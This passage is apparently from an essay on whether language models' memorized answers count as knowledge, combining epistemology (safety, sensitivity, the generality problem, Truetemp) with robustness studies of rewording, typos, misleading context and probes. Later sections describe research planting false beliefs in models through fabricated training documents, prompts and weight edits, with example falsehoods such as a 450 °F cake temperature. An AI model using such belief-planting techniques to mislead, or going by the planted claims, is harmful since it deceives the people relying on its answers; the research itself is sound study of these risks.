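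The SimpleQA figures also count "I don't know" as a failure. As with the town hall, declining to answer counts against adherence but not against safety. This matters most for GPT-4o, which declined to answer 55.8 percent of the original questions and 63.6 percent of the rewordings. Its share of false answers fell from 24.4 to 19.1 percent. Many of the correct answers it lost must have become refusals, or become false answers while other false answers became refusals, so the 31.9 percent in the table is a poor measure of how often rewording led it into error. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model that declined only about 5 percent of the time, lost 16.6 percent of its correct answers, and most of those losses were probably false answers.

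Average accuracy would have hidden nearly all of this. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. When the questions were reworded, it lost about 45 of those, going by the majority, and gained about 46 others, so its accuracy went from 38.3 to 38.4 percent. Safety is a property of particular answers, and even a large drop in accuracy would not show which of the correct answers had been fragile.

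Every model in the table lost a much larger share of its correct answers on SimpleQA than on GSM8K, which could reflect the kind of task or its difficulty. A model can usually answer a SimpleQA question only by recalling something, whereas it can work out a GSM8K problem. But SimpleQA is also much harder. GPT-4.1 got 94 percent of the GSM8K problems right, and a model may be unstable near the limit of what it can do, whether it is recalling or calculating. Rates were much lower on TruthfulQA than on SimpleQA, although TruthfulQA also tests factual knowledge, and it is easier for these models.

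Faghih and colleagues conclude from the cases where rewording helped that memorization does not fully explain how well models do on public tests. If it did, rewording should mostly hurt their performance. But GPT-4.1 answered most of the rewordings correctly for 22.4 percent of the GSM8K problems it had failed in their original wording. This is good evidence for their conclusion, though it doesn't show which individual answers came from memory.

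None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the rates are out of date. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 suggests that newer models change their answers less often. Letting Qwen-3 32B reason at length before it answered cut its rate on TruthfulQA from 10.7 to 4.4 percent. Its rate on SimpleQA rose from 32.6 to 40.6 percent, but the model had answered so few of those questions correctly that the rise may be chance.

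### Typing errors and changes of format

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) simulates typing errors by changing, doubling or deleting letters in 10, 30 or 50 percent of a question's words. One altered question begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens". A ten-word question has one misspelling at 10 percent, which is an ordinary slip, and five at 50 percent, which few people would fail to notice before sending. Averaging the three levels would therefore mix nearby worlds with fairly distant ones.

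*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports results by kind and severity of change. Golsefid tested four models on 4,473 variants of 100 GSM8K problems. The strongest, o4-mini, solved 98 percent of the original problems and scored between 96.5 and 98.9 percent on reworded, misspelled and reformatted versions, even though the scoring gave the most heavily altered problems the most weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3 percent on the originals and between 91.7 and 94.6 percent on the altered versions. Misspellings seriously hurt only the smallest model, phi4-mini, whose score fell from 72.3 to 47.2 percent.

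So ordinary slips reduce accuracy very little on simple arithmetic problems for capable models, including some that were no longer new in 2026. But this does not show that the models worked the problems out. Golsefid kept the numbers and correct answers the same in these variants, and the original problems have been public since 2021. A network that had memorized the answers and could recognize the problems despite the misspellings would also have done well.

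### When the right answer changes

Changing a question so that its correct answer also changes can expose a network that has memorized answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why. Some models gave correct answers to mathematical problems before producing any reasoning steps, which might mean that they had worked out the answers internally or that they had memorized them. If a model is reciting a memorized answer, a small edit that changes the correct answer should leave its output mostly unchanged, while a rewording may make it fail. If it is reasoning, its answer should change with the edit but not with the rewording.

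*MemoReason* (2026) compares the two kinds of change directly. Nine models read documents and answered questions that required some reasoning about them, first with familiar people, places and numbers in the documents and then with fictitious ones. Suppose a document says that a famous chemist was born in 1867 and won a prize in 1903, and the altered version gives an invented chemist's dates. The correct answer to "How old was she when she won?" changes, but the answer to "Did she win it before she turned forty?" may stay the same.

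Where the right answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious documents. For questions that required arithmetic, six had significant drops of between 4.7 and 7.2 percent. Where the right answer stayed the same, the effects ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. This difference suggests that the models sometimes relied on memorized information about the familiar case, because invented names that only made the documents harder to read should have affected both kinds of question about equally. The drops were small, though, so the models mostly answered from the text they were given.

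*MatheMagic* (2025) goes further and changes the rules of arithmetic. A model sees worked examples that follow the new rules and has to apply those rules to another problem. Even the strongest models tested often fell back on ordinary arithmetic. This clearly shows a habit persisting when it should not, but it has little to do with safety. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot for 7 × 8 could easily have meant something other than ordinary multiplication, so the worlds in which the habit leads to error are mostly remote.

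Golsefid's tests included another change of this kind, in which the question had an impossible premise and the right response was to point out the problem. An invented example is a baker who bakes 40 loaves and sells 60 of them. The three larger models pointed out the impossibility in only 7 or 8 percent of cases, and otherwise usually did the sum and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, pointed it out in 47 percent. Misspellings had hardly affected o4-mini, so its steadiness under changes that preserved the answer did not predict how it would respond when the right answer changed.

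These failures were probably not recitation, since doing the sum with an impossible number takes some calculation. They still count against method-wide safety if a user could easily have typed an impossible problem. Golsefid's problems were deliberate traps, but typing "60" instead of "30" could also make a problem impossible.

### Whether the fragile answers were memorized

The town hall answer counts as memorized because of where it came from, whether or not it survives rewording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) comes close to making memorized answers fragile by definition. It defines memorization as the near-exact recall of text that a model has seen before, which typically succeeds only when the wording changes very little. If we classified answers that way, it would be no discovery that memorized answers fail when the wording changes a lot.

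Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, run into this difficulty. They asked four models to invent tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident they could do. They then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15 percent, producing 408 new tasks for each model. The models judged many of these tasks to be beyond them, including 79 percent for GPT-4o and 46 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence came from memorized solutions.

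That may be right, but they did not check whether the original tasks were in the training data. A model might become less confident for other reasons, such as instructions in German attached to data in English. Also, the model changed its judgment about whether it could do the task, which is a different proposition from the answer to the task. The results show that these judgments were unstable, but they don't show that memorized answers are unsafe.

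*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) comes closer to a proper comparison by testing models on new questions they could not have seen. The original questions came from MNLI, a well-known collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Language models still do surprisingly well on MNLI when all the nouns are deleted. Memory of the pairs could explain this, but eight models did nearly as well without the nouns on new pairs written in the same style, keeping 50 to 75 percent of their accuracy above chance. On new pairs without MNLI's cues that give away the answer, they kept only 37 to 57 percent.

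So a good part of what looked like memory was a shortcut, because the models had learned which phrasings tend to go with which answer. This did not hold for every kind of damage, since the order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained. The correct answers for most of the new pairs also came from a single person, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that an answer is not necessarily memorized just because it survives when it should not.

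Researchers could test this more directly by training many small networks with and without particular sentences, as Zhang and colleagues did, to find out which answers depend on them. They could then reword the questions and compare how often the answers change, both for answers that depend heavily on one sentence and for equally accurate answers that do not. Matching for accuracy would control for the greater difficulty of obscure facts.

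### False claims in the prompt

The text around a question can also change while the question stays the same. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always gave the right name for a Brazilian mathematician who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to another Brazilian mathematician when other speakers in the conversation agreed on that wrong answer.

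All 995 answers counted as settled under repeated sampling. Getting the same answer 30 times shows that randomness in picking tokens is unlikely to produce an error, but it does not test for other causes of error.

How much this matters for safety depends on where people use the model. A question typed into an empty chat window is unlikely to include statements from several people who agree on a falsehood, but a model that reads web pages or works alongside other models could easily receive them. Because Xu and colleagues chose the false claims for their plausibility, their figures are closer to the effect of a capable adversary than to that of ordinary mistakes on the web.

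They also found a way to predict which answers would give way. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight related ones. For the town hall, these might include the name of the architect and the year of the rebuilding. Each fact then received the score

p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model gets the main question right and the other terms are how often it gets the related ones right. If the model always gets the date of the fire right, but gets three related questions right 90, 90 and 10 percent of the time, the score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.43.

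Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35 percent of facts by this score, using only questions that the model had always answered correctly. When other speakers interfered, the Qwen3 model lost 17.6 percent of the high-scoring answers and 28.8 percent of the low-scoring ones. Three other models showed similar differences. The accuracy figures exclude replies that named no person or thing, so these losses were false answers rather than refusals.

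Xu and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model has memorized an isolated fact. The town hall's date would be an example, because nothing else in the training data relates to it. But a low score might also mean that the subject is obscure and that the model saw the fact only a few times. Even where scores were low, most answers stayed the same when the question changed slightly.

### Signals inside the network

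All these tests measure a model's outputs. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the instability also appears in the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that when a language model processes a statement, this activity tends to differ depending on whether the statement is true. A small classifier called a probe can learn to use that difference to tell true statements from false ones.

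Haller and colleagues altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translation into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each set of statements was to the model by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token as it came. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one in 100, it would be 100. For models whose training data is public, low perplexity went with phrases that were common in that data.

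On simple statements in their original form, the probes for one Llama model with 8 billion weights ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96 percent of the time. The ranking became less accurate as perplexity rose and the statements looked less like training text, and the same happened across four sets of questions and ten models. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered set, so the decline was not just due to probes trained on clean text failing on messy text.

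A separate analysis covered only the questions that the Llama model had answered correctly in their original form. The probes were more accurate on these to begin with, but their accuracy fell about as steeply when the wording changed. A correct answer on a test therefore did not indicate that the internal signal would stay reliable after rewording.

Resemblance to training text explains only some of the results. Translation barely raised perplexity but did more damage than changes that raised it much more. Topics whose questions looked familiar to the model, such as American history, were sometimes among the least robust, which seems to conflict with the idea that more training text on a subject produces steadier knowledge of it. The models were also fairly old by late 2026; the newest were from the Gemma 3 family. The largest Llama model did worst with one kind of probe, but when Haller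 and colleagues instead asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, larger ones were slightly steadier.

None of this shows that particular answers were unsafe. Like accuracy, the probes' scores are averages over many statements, and a weaker signal does not have to change the answer. In an example from Vandenburgh, a program has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3 depending on y, so y affects the calculation. But both values are above 0.5, and z is always 0 when x is 0, so the program never makes a mistake.

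A model's output may also change while something inside it stays the same. The probes read the activity at the last token of a statement, and a signal that has faded there might survive elsewhere. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that a model got wrong in one wording and right in another, so its weights presumably held what it needed for the right answer both times. A network that answers "1847" to one version of the town hall question may still contain a strong trace of "1874" that the wording did not bring out. To find out, researchers would have to compare the activity inside the network on questions where its answer changes with the activity on questions where it does not.

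## Whether an instilled correct answer can be knowledge

Training left the correct answer, "1874", in the network's weights, but neither the network nor the company that trained it checked when the town hall burned down. Whether the answer passes the sensitivity and safety tests depends on what we count as the network's method, because both tests hold the method fixed. An answer that passes both tests may still not be knowledge.

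### Three descriptions of one method

When the network answers "1874", we can accurately describe what it does in at least three ways:

- It recalls this stored pair: the question about the town hall and the answer "1874".
- It maps an input to an output, as it does with anything a user types.
- It trains on records, then recalls what they contained.

Suppose the method is to recall this stored pair. The pair includes the answer, so the network answers "1874" in every world where it uses the method. In the closest worlds where the hall did not burn in 1874 and the network still recalls this pair, it is wrong, so the answer is insensitive. But the answer does well on method-wide safety. If the hall had burned the following January, the clerk would probably have written 1875 and the network would have stored a different pair, so that world doesn't count. The method fails only if the fire was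 in another year and the pair still contains "1874", as when the clerk writes the old year in January out of habit.

If the method is to run these weights on whatever the user types, the answer is insensitive because the weights are fixed, as on the short reading. It also lacks method-wide safety, because the user could easily have asked about a fire in the next town and received an invented year.

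If the method is to train on records and then recall them, the answer is sensitive, provided that both links between the fire and the answer hold. Whether it is also safe across the whole method depends on what counts as a record. If any training text counts, the method also produces false answers from hoaxes and out-of-date pages, so it isn't safe. If only careful registers and faithful copies count, the answer is safe as long as the network recalls them dependably. The invented year for the next town doesn't count against safety here, because the network has no record of that fire to recall. But a reworded question that brings out "1847" shows that the recall is not dependable.

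| Description of the method | Sensitive? | Method-wide safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall this stored pair | No | Yes, unless a slip like the clerk's in January could easily have happened |
| Map any input to an output | No | No |
| Train on any text, then recall | Yes, if both links hold | No |
| Train on careful records, then recall dependably | Yes, if both links hold | Yes |

So the answer is sensitive but unsafe on only one of these descriptions, the one that counts any text as a record. It is easy to reach the same verdict mistakenly by switching methods halfway through the argument, tracing the date back to the clerk to show that the answer is sensitive and then running the finished weights on other questions to show that it is unsafe.

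### The generality problem

This is a known difficulty for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no track record. Only types of process can be reliable, and these events belong to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is usually very unreliable. A reliabilist has to say which type's reliability determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

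Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type, and the rule must not presuppose the verdict. They compare a theory without such a rule to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, when we decide which horses are suitable by seeing which ones win. The table's last row could have the same problem. If we call a register careful only when its entries turn out to be true, "careful records" explains nothing. We would need features we can check without knowing the right answer, such as whether the clerk wrote the entry within a week and a second official signed it.

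Conee and Feldman look for a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of the conversation, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak". Safety has the same problem, as Williamson accepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes methods very finely and includes circumstances outside the believer's head. Judging from a man's ring that he is married is one method if he reliably wears it and another if he does not. Learning from a careful clerk and from a careless one would likewise be different methods, even if no user of the network can tell which clerk it was. Nozick instead holds that a difference between methods must be accessible to the person using them.

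Two networks could have exactly the same weights even though one learned "1874" from the encyclopedia and the other from a novelist who made up a date for the fire and happened to get the year right. If methods depend only on what is inside the system, the two networks use the same method. But only the first network's answer would have been different if the hall had burned in another year, which is a good reason to count an answer's history as part of the method.

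Including the history raises the further question of how far back the method goes. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, compares a belief to the end of a journey. A traveler who reaches a friend's apartment in New York completes both a walk from the subway and a trip from Michigan. If she is good at finding her way on foot but bad at getting to the airport on time, her last step completes both a reliable process and an unreliable one. Similarly, the network's answer completes both a recall that took a fraction of a second and a process that began with the clerk.

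One solution is to mention the earlier steps when describing the last one. Weatherson imagines hearing an astrologer predict that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believing it, and deducing that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is valid, but it is best described as deduction from an unreliably formed belief. Similarly, we could describe the network's last step as recalling what it learned from a copy of a register.

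Weatherson doubts that this always works. Someone might read a device, believe what it shows, and conclude that the device is accurate. Each step looks reliable, but together they are an absurd way to check a device. A user could make a similar mistake by asking the network when the hall burned and what year the register gives, getting "1874" both times, and concluding that the register is right. Both answers may be reliable, but comparing them doesn't test the register, because both come from it.

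In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes that we decide how broad a process is by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Multiplying with a lookup table is a different process from adding repeatedly, even when the products are the same. But psychologists do not divide processes without limit, and nobody thinks that people use one visual process to recognize ukuleles and another to recognize candles. Lyons also classifies processes by their parameters, general conditions that affect how an algorithm runs, such as drunkenness or poor light.

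Lyons writes about human minds, but the idea applies fairly well to networks. Recalling "56" would be a different process from calculating it. Recalling the dates of two different fires would probably be the same process, so the stored-pair description is too narrow. The description "mapping any input to an output" is too broad if the network recalls dates with one algorithm and does sums with another. The strength of the trace left by training could be a parameter, in which case a firmly stored date would belong to a different type from a year invented from almost nothing, even if the same algorithm produced both. To apply this, researchers would have to find out which algorithms a network uses.

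Even then, we would not know whether the method begins with the clerk, because Lyons deliberately leaves open whether the process of remembering something includes learning it.

### The pupil and the textbook

Suppose a pupil reads in a good textbook that the town hall burned down in 1874 and memorizes the sentence by repeating it. She has never seen the town's records, and if someone asks how she knows, she can only say that it was in the book. Most people would still say that she knows the date.

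Her belief matches the fact because a historian checked the register, the textbook printed the finding, and she remembered it. Many philosophers think testimony can pass on knowledge this way. If the historian knows the date and tells her, she can know it too, without repeating the research. As with the network, her belief is sensitive only if her method includes how she learned the date.

Training resembles the textbook in why the answer matches the fact. In both cases someone recorded the fact, others copied the record, and the copy left a trace. Reynolds says that networks trained on text inherit patterns of testimony, but adds that testimony backed by records, instruments and correction matters differently from an isolated report. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported if it comes from a calibrated test, but poorly supported if a network writes it because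 such numbers suit such reports. A network could also produce "1874" because it sounds right for a fire in an old building, and that answer would not be preserved testimony even if it were true.

Reynolds also warns against counting too much as part of what produces a network's answers. If all the practices behind its training text counted, every network would get credit for the whole of human science. So any support the town hall answer inherits must come from the way this particular date reached the network.

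The pupil and the network differ in two ways. If someone asks the pupil about the fire in the next town, she will probably say that she doesn't know, whereas the network will probably give a year. The pupil also took the sentence as a historian's claim and might not have believed it in a comic book, whereas the training step that stored the date would have stored one from a novel in the same way. How much this second difference matters depends on what testimony requires of the listener. If the listener only has to preserve what a knowledgeable speaker said, the network's answer has a good claim to be knowledge. If the listener also has to be able to tell trustworthy speakers from others, storing the date isn't enough for the network to know it.

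Some instilled answers do not even have a suitable source. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traces where chatbots get their statements about their own minds. The standard denial was almost absent from the vast body of text the models first trained on, but common in the small, carefully chosen set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst assesses such statements using two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation. After training, the statements still change with the framing of the question and do not depend on the model's internal state, so Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. Suppose a chatbot has learned to say, correctly, that it is not conscious. The people who wrote the examples could have written the same words if it had been conscious. The town hall's date, by contrast, got into the encyclopedia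 because of the fire.

### Truetemp's implant

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a case in which reliable beliefs seem to fall short of knowledge. As *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes it, a surgeon secretly puts a tiny device in Mr. Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to think of it. He is only slightly puzzled by how often he has these thoughts, and he never checks them against a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp surely does not know this.

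Truetemp passes both tests. If it had been 90 degrees, he would have believed that it was 90, and the device would have given him true beliefs about other temperatures too. His beliefs match the facts because a working instrument produces them. So if Lehrer is right, a belief can be sensitive and have method-wide safety without being knowledge.

But people's judgments about this case are not very stable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg's *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (2008) found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows if they had first read a clear case of knowledge than if they read about Truetemp first. Beebe's *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (2004) looked at studies of real people who had gained new senses. For them, adapting was long and difficult, so Truetemp's designers would have had to give him a good deal of rewired circuitry and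 new skills along with the device. Beebe finds that readers who realize this no longer think his beliefs unjustified.

Another response is to accept both verdicts. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* suggest that Lehrer is analyzing what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, while reliabilists are explaining animal knowledge, which requires no reflection on where the information came from. Truetemp could have animal knowledge of the temperature. The notes add that we are often tempted to say that computers possess information this way too. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can acquire another modest kind of knowledge, tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. A network's memorized date might therefore be knowledge in a modest sense without being the kind Lehrer has in mind.

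Training is like Truetemp's surgery in that other people supplied the answers and the recipient did nothing to check them. But Truetemp's device keeps measuring the temperature, whereas the network's weights are frozen. A closer case is a surgeon who looks up a reading in a reliable weather log and implants the belief that it was 104 degrees at noon on a certain day in 1901. That belief might be as sensitive and as safe as the pupil's belief about the fire. If the pupil has knowledge and the patient does not, something other than sensitivity or safety must explain the difference, perhaps that the pupil read the sentence, understood it and accepted it.

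*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* holds that Truetemp lacks virtue in either of two senses. One is skill, like that of an archer who has practiced for years under a teacher. The other is good intellectual character: Truetemp is neither curious about his strange thoughts nor careful about accepting them, though the surgery is to blame for that. A network's training is more like the archer's practice than like surgery, because the training program repeatedly corrects the network. But this practice mainly builds a general skill at predicting text, and it is less clear that storing one date exercises a skill in finding out when things happened.

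### Temp and the hidden helper

Pritchard's (2012) *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* describes a man named Temp who forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random. But whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper who controls the heating makes the room match the reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true.

Temp's beliefs are also safe, and by the usual test they are sensitive. If the room had been at a different temperature when he looked, that would have been because the thermometer showed a different reading. Pritchard thinks Temp would satisfy any condition meant to rule out luck, yet Temp clearly doesn't know the temperature. The direction of fit is wrong, since the temperature follows his beliefs rather than the other way around.

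Training differs from Temp's case because it adjusts the network to match the encyclopedia, and the network's answer has no effect on the year the hall burned. But a network's answer can become like Temp's belief. Suppose a network wrongly tells people that a café opens at nine, and so many customers turn up then that the owner starts opening at nine. The answer is now true, but only because the café's hours changed to match it.

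Temp's case becomes much more like training with a small change, in which the helper leaves the heating alone, reads a good thermometer in the next room, and sets the needle of the broken one to match. Temp's beliefs then follow the temperature, and he is almost in the position of someone who hears it from a reliable witness. The helper has done nearly all the work of making those beliefs correct, as the clerk and the editor did for the network. Whether Temp knows the temperature depends on how much he must contribute himself.

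### How much ability knowledge requires

Pritchard's solution is to add an ability condition to safety. This condition requires a person's true belief to be the product of their cognitive ability. A cognitive ability is, at a minimum, a reliable belief-forming disposition that is suitably integrated with the person's other belief-forming dispositions. Pritchard illustrates the need for this condition with Alvin, whose unusual brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. His belief is bound to be true, but it isn't knowledge, because no ability of his produced it.

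A chatbot can be in Alvin's position. Suppose its developers train it on example dialogues in which it says that it was trained on example dialogues. The training that makes it say this also makes it true. The answer is perfectly safe, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot having any ability to find out about itself.

Pritchard distinguishes two versions of the ability condition. On the weak version, ability must produce the belief, and the belief must be true. On the strong version, the person must be right because of their ability, so that they deserve most of the credit. The pupil fits the strong version poorly, since the historian seems to deserve more credit than she does. If we want to say that she knows, the weak version is the better choice, because she did use her ability to read and remember.

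A network could meet the weak version if its recall were reliable and well integrated. In Faghih and colleagues' rewording tests, GPT-4.1's recall of obscure facts was decent but far from perfect. Integration is harder to establish for an isolated date. If the network gives the date "1874" but also generates the claim that the original hall hosted a ball in 1880, the date is not well connected to the rest of its output. The philosopher Turri's theory, abilism, bases knowledge on ability and rejects the usual assumption that knowledge has to be reliable. On a view like this, an answer from unreliable recall could still be knowledge, but only if an ability of the network produced it.

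One project adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, including justified true belief and belief that comes from intellectual virtue, but neither sensitivity nor safety was among the five. The researchers also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things.

### Functions acquired through selection

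In *Etiological Proper Function and the Safety Condition*, Mortini tries to exclude Temp without adding an ability condition. Mortini uses a theory on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why it was selected. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Mortini then counts a belief as safe if it stays true in most of the close worlds where the believer uses the same properly functioning method in the same appropriate environment. An appropriate environment is one similar enough to the one where the method acquired its function.

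Temp's belief is unsafe on this account because thermometers did not acquire their function in rooms with hidden helpers, and without the helper the broken thermometer would mislead him. A brain lesion that produces accurate beliefs has no function, and the function of a horoscope has nothing to do with truth. Learning can also create functions. Mortini suggests that a music lover who learns to tell Schönberg from Berg has acquired a method whose function is to distinguish them.

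Training selects changes to a network's weights, so it could plausibly give the weights functions. But in the first stage of training, "1874" changed the weights because it was the next token in a sentence, and a clerk's mistaken "1847" would have changed them for the same reason. This suggests that their function is to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If the company later rewards the network for answers that experts have marked correct, it is more plausible that the network has the function of answering truly.

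The function also determines which errors count. An invented year for the next town's fire counts against the answer "1874" if training selected the network for answering factual questions in general, but is irrelevant if training selected it only for repeating an encyclopedia. We still have to choose how broadly to describe the method, but we can now base the choice on evidence about what the company rewarded.

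Mortini also allows that different parts of an instrument can have different functions. For example, a height gauge measures a mountain precisely, rounds the result and then displays "small", "medium" or "high". Even if the rounding part is broken and off by up to a meter, the reading "high" is still safe. The same reasoning would apply to a network that is reliable about the century of a fire but not the year.

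The weakest part of the account is its notion of an appropriate environment. Mortini concedes that the theory gives no airtight way to identify one, so a defender of the network could still dismiss any wording it answered incorrectly as too unlike the training text.

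## Robustness as a test of latent knowledge

People who want to find out what a network knows can rarely settle how far back its method goes or which environments are appropriate for it. It is much easier to check whether an answer holds up when they reword the question, argue with the network or examine its internal activity. Several researchers have therefore tied what a model knows or believes to some form of robustness. We can judge their proposals by how they handle four answers:

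- A brittle truth: a network answers "1874" to one wording of the town hall question and "1847" to another.
- A robust truth: a network that memorized the same date answers "1874" to every wording.
- A planted falsehood: after training on fabricated documents, a network insists that cakes bake best at 450 °F (232 °C), although the usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C).
- A stuck answer: a network gives 56 as the product of 7 and 8, and also as the product of 7 and 9.

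### Planting a belief

The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum and colleagues tried to make language models believe false claims and measured how deeply the models believed them. They count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much like what it learned in ordinary training.

The 24 false claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were about earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour. Some were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance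 (it weakens with the square). Each claim came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including supporting reasons and consequences.

They then tried three ways of planting each claim in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. In the first, they put a persuasive text in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 that another model had written. In the second, they edited the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. In the third, which took the most work, they had a model write 40,000 documents supporting the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

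To test whether Llama used a claim, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the cake claim, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth. Prompting and document training worked well, except on the blatantly false claims. Editing the weights mostly failed. The false law of gravity affected one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

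When the researchers challenged the model, beliefs that came from a prompt often collapsed, but most of those that came from training on documents survived. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The document-trained model often tried to persuade its opponent, citing details from the fabricated world.

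Extra reasoning made almost no difference. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, instructed to look for contradictions with other known facts, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

Slocum and colleagues checked whether the document-trained model was only pretending by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. The ordinary model did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, so the document-trained model was probably not just pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that role-play remains a concern. Researchers have to use essentially the same tests to find out whether planting a belief worked and whether an untouched model believes something, so any weakness in those tests affects both findings.

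For the internal comparison, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activity for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

### Where planting failed

The blatantly false claims were much more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

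The researchers also tested a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model, in which they had planted 20 false and 20 true claims. They added 20 topics with no planted claims, trained the probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after training and three of the five about earlier events.

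Planting some true claims was a good precaution, because otherwise the probe could have learned just to detect whether a claim had been planted. The probe may still have relied on the wording of the fabricated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. So its success does not show that the model disbelieved the claims the probe flagged.

The best predictor of whether planting succeeded was the probability the model assigned to the false claim beforehand. A planted claim competes with what the model has already learned, and gravity appears in a great deal of text. Almost nothing would compete with a false date for an obscure fire, so "1873" would probably be one of the easiest falsehoods to plant.

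Variety in the documents helped too. With the total fixed at 40,000, documents of many kinds worked about as well on direct questions as paraphrases of a single description, but they made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered, since the model believed a claim just as firmly whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. A true date from a single carefully kept register could therefore produce a shallower belief than a lie spread across thousands of varied documents.

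*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to plant false facts with less work. The method trains a model once to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as it treats facts from its original training. The results came close to those of training on documents separately for each claim on some tests and fell short on others, but kept improving as the training covered more claims. If the method were perfected, anyone who could write to that part of the prompt could give the model a deep belief.

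### Stable internal states

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for robustness in models' internal activity. They gave 4,411 factual questions and mathematical problems to 16 models, first in their original form and then with changes to the wording, format, surrounding text or language. Each time, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer.

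Translating a question into French moves the internal states for all questions in a similar way, so they first removed the movement that each kind of change had in common. This was over 93 percent of the total, measured by squared distance. They divided what remained by the typical distance between the states for two different facts of the same kind. If d is the result, taking the median over the kinds of change and averaging over the last quarter of the model's layers, then

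stability = 1 / (1 + d).

If rewording the town hall question moves the state a quarter of the typical distance between the states for two towns' fires, d is 0.25 and the stability is 0.8. If rewording moves it the full distance, d is 1 and the stability is 0.5.

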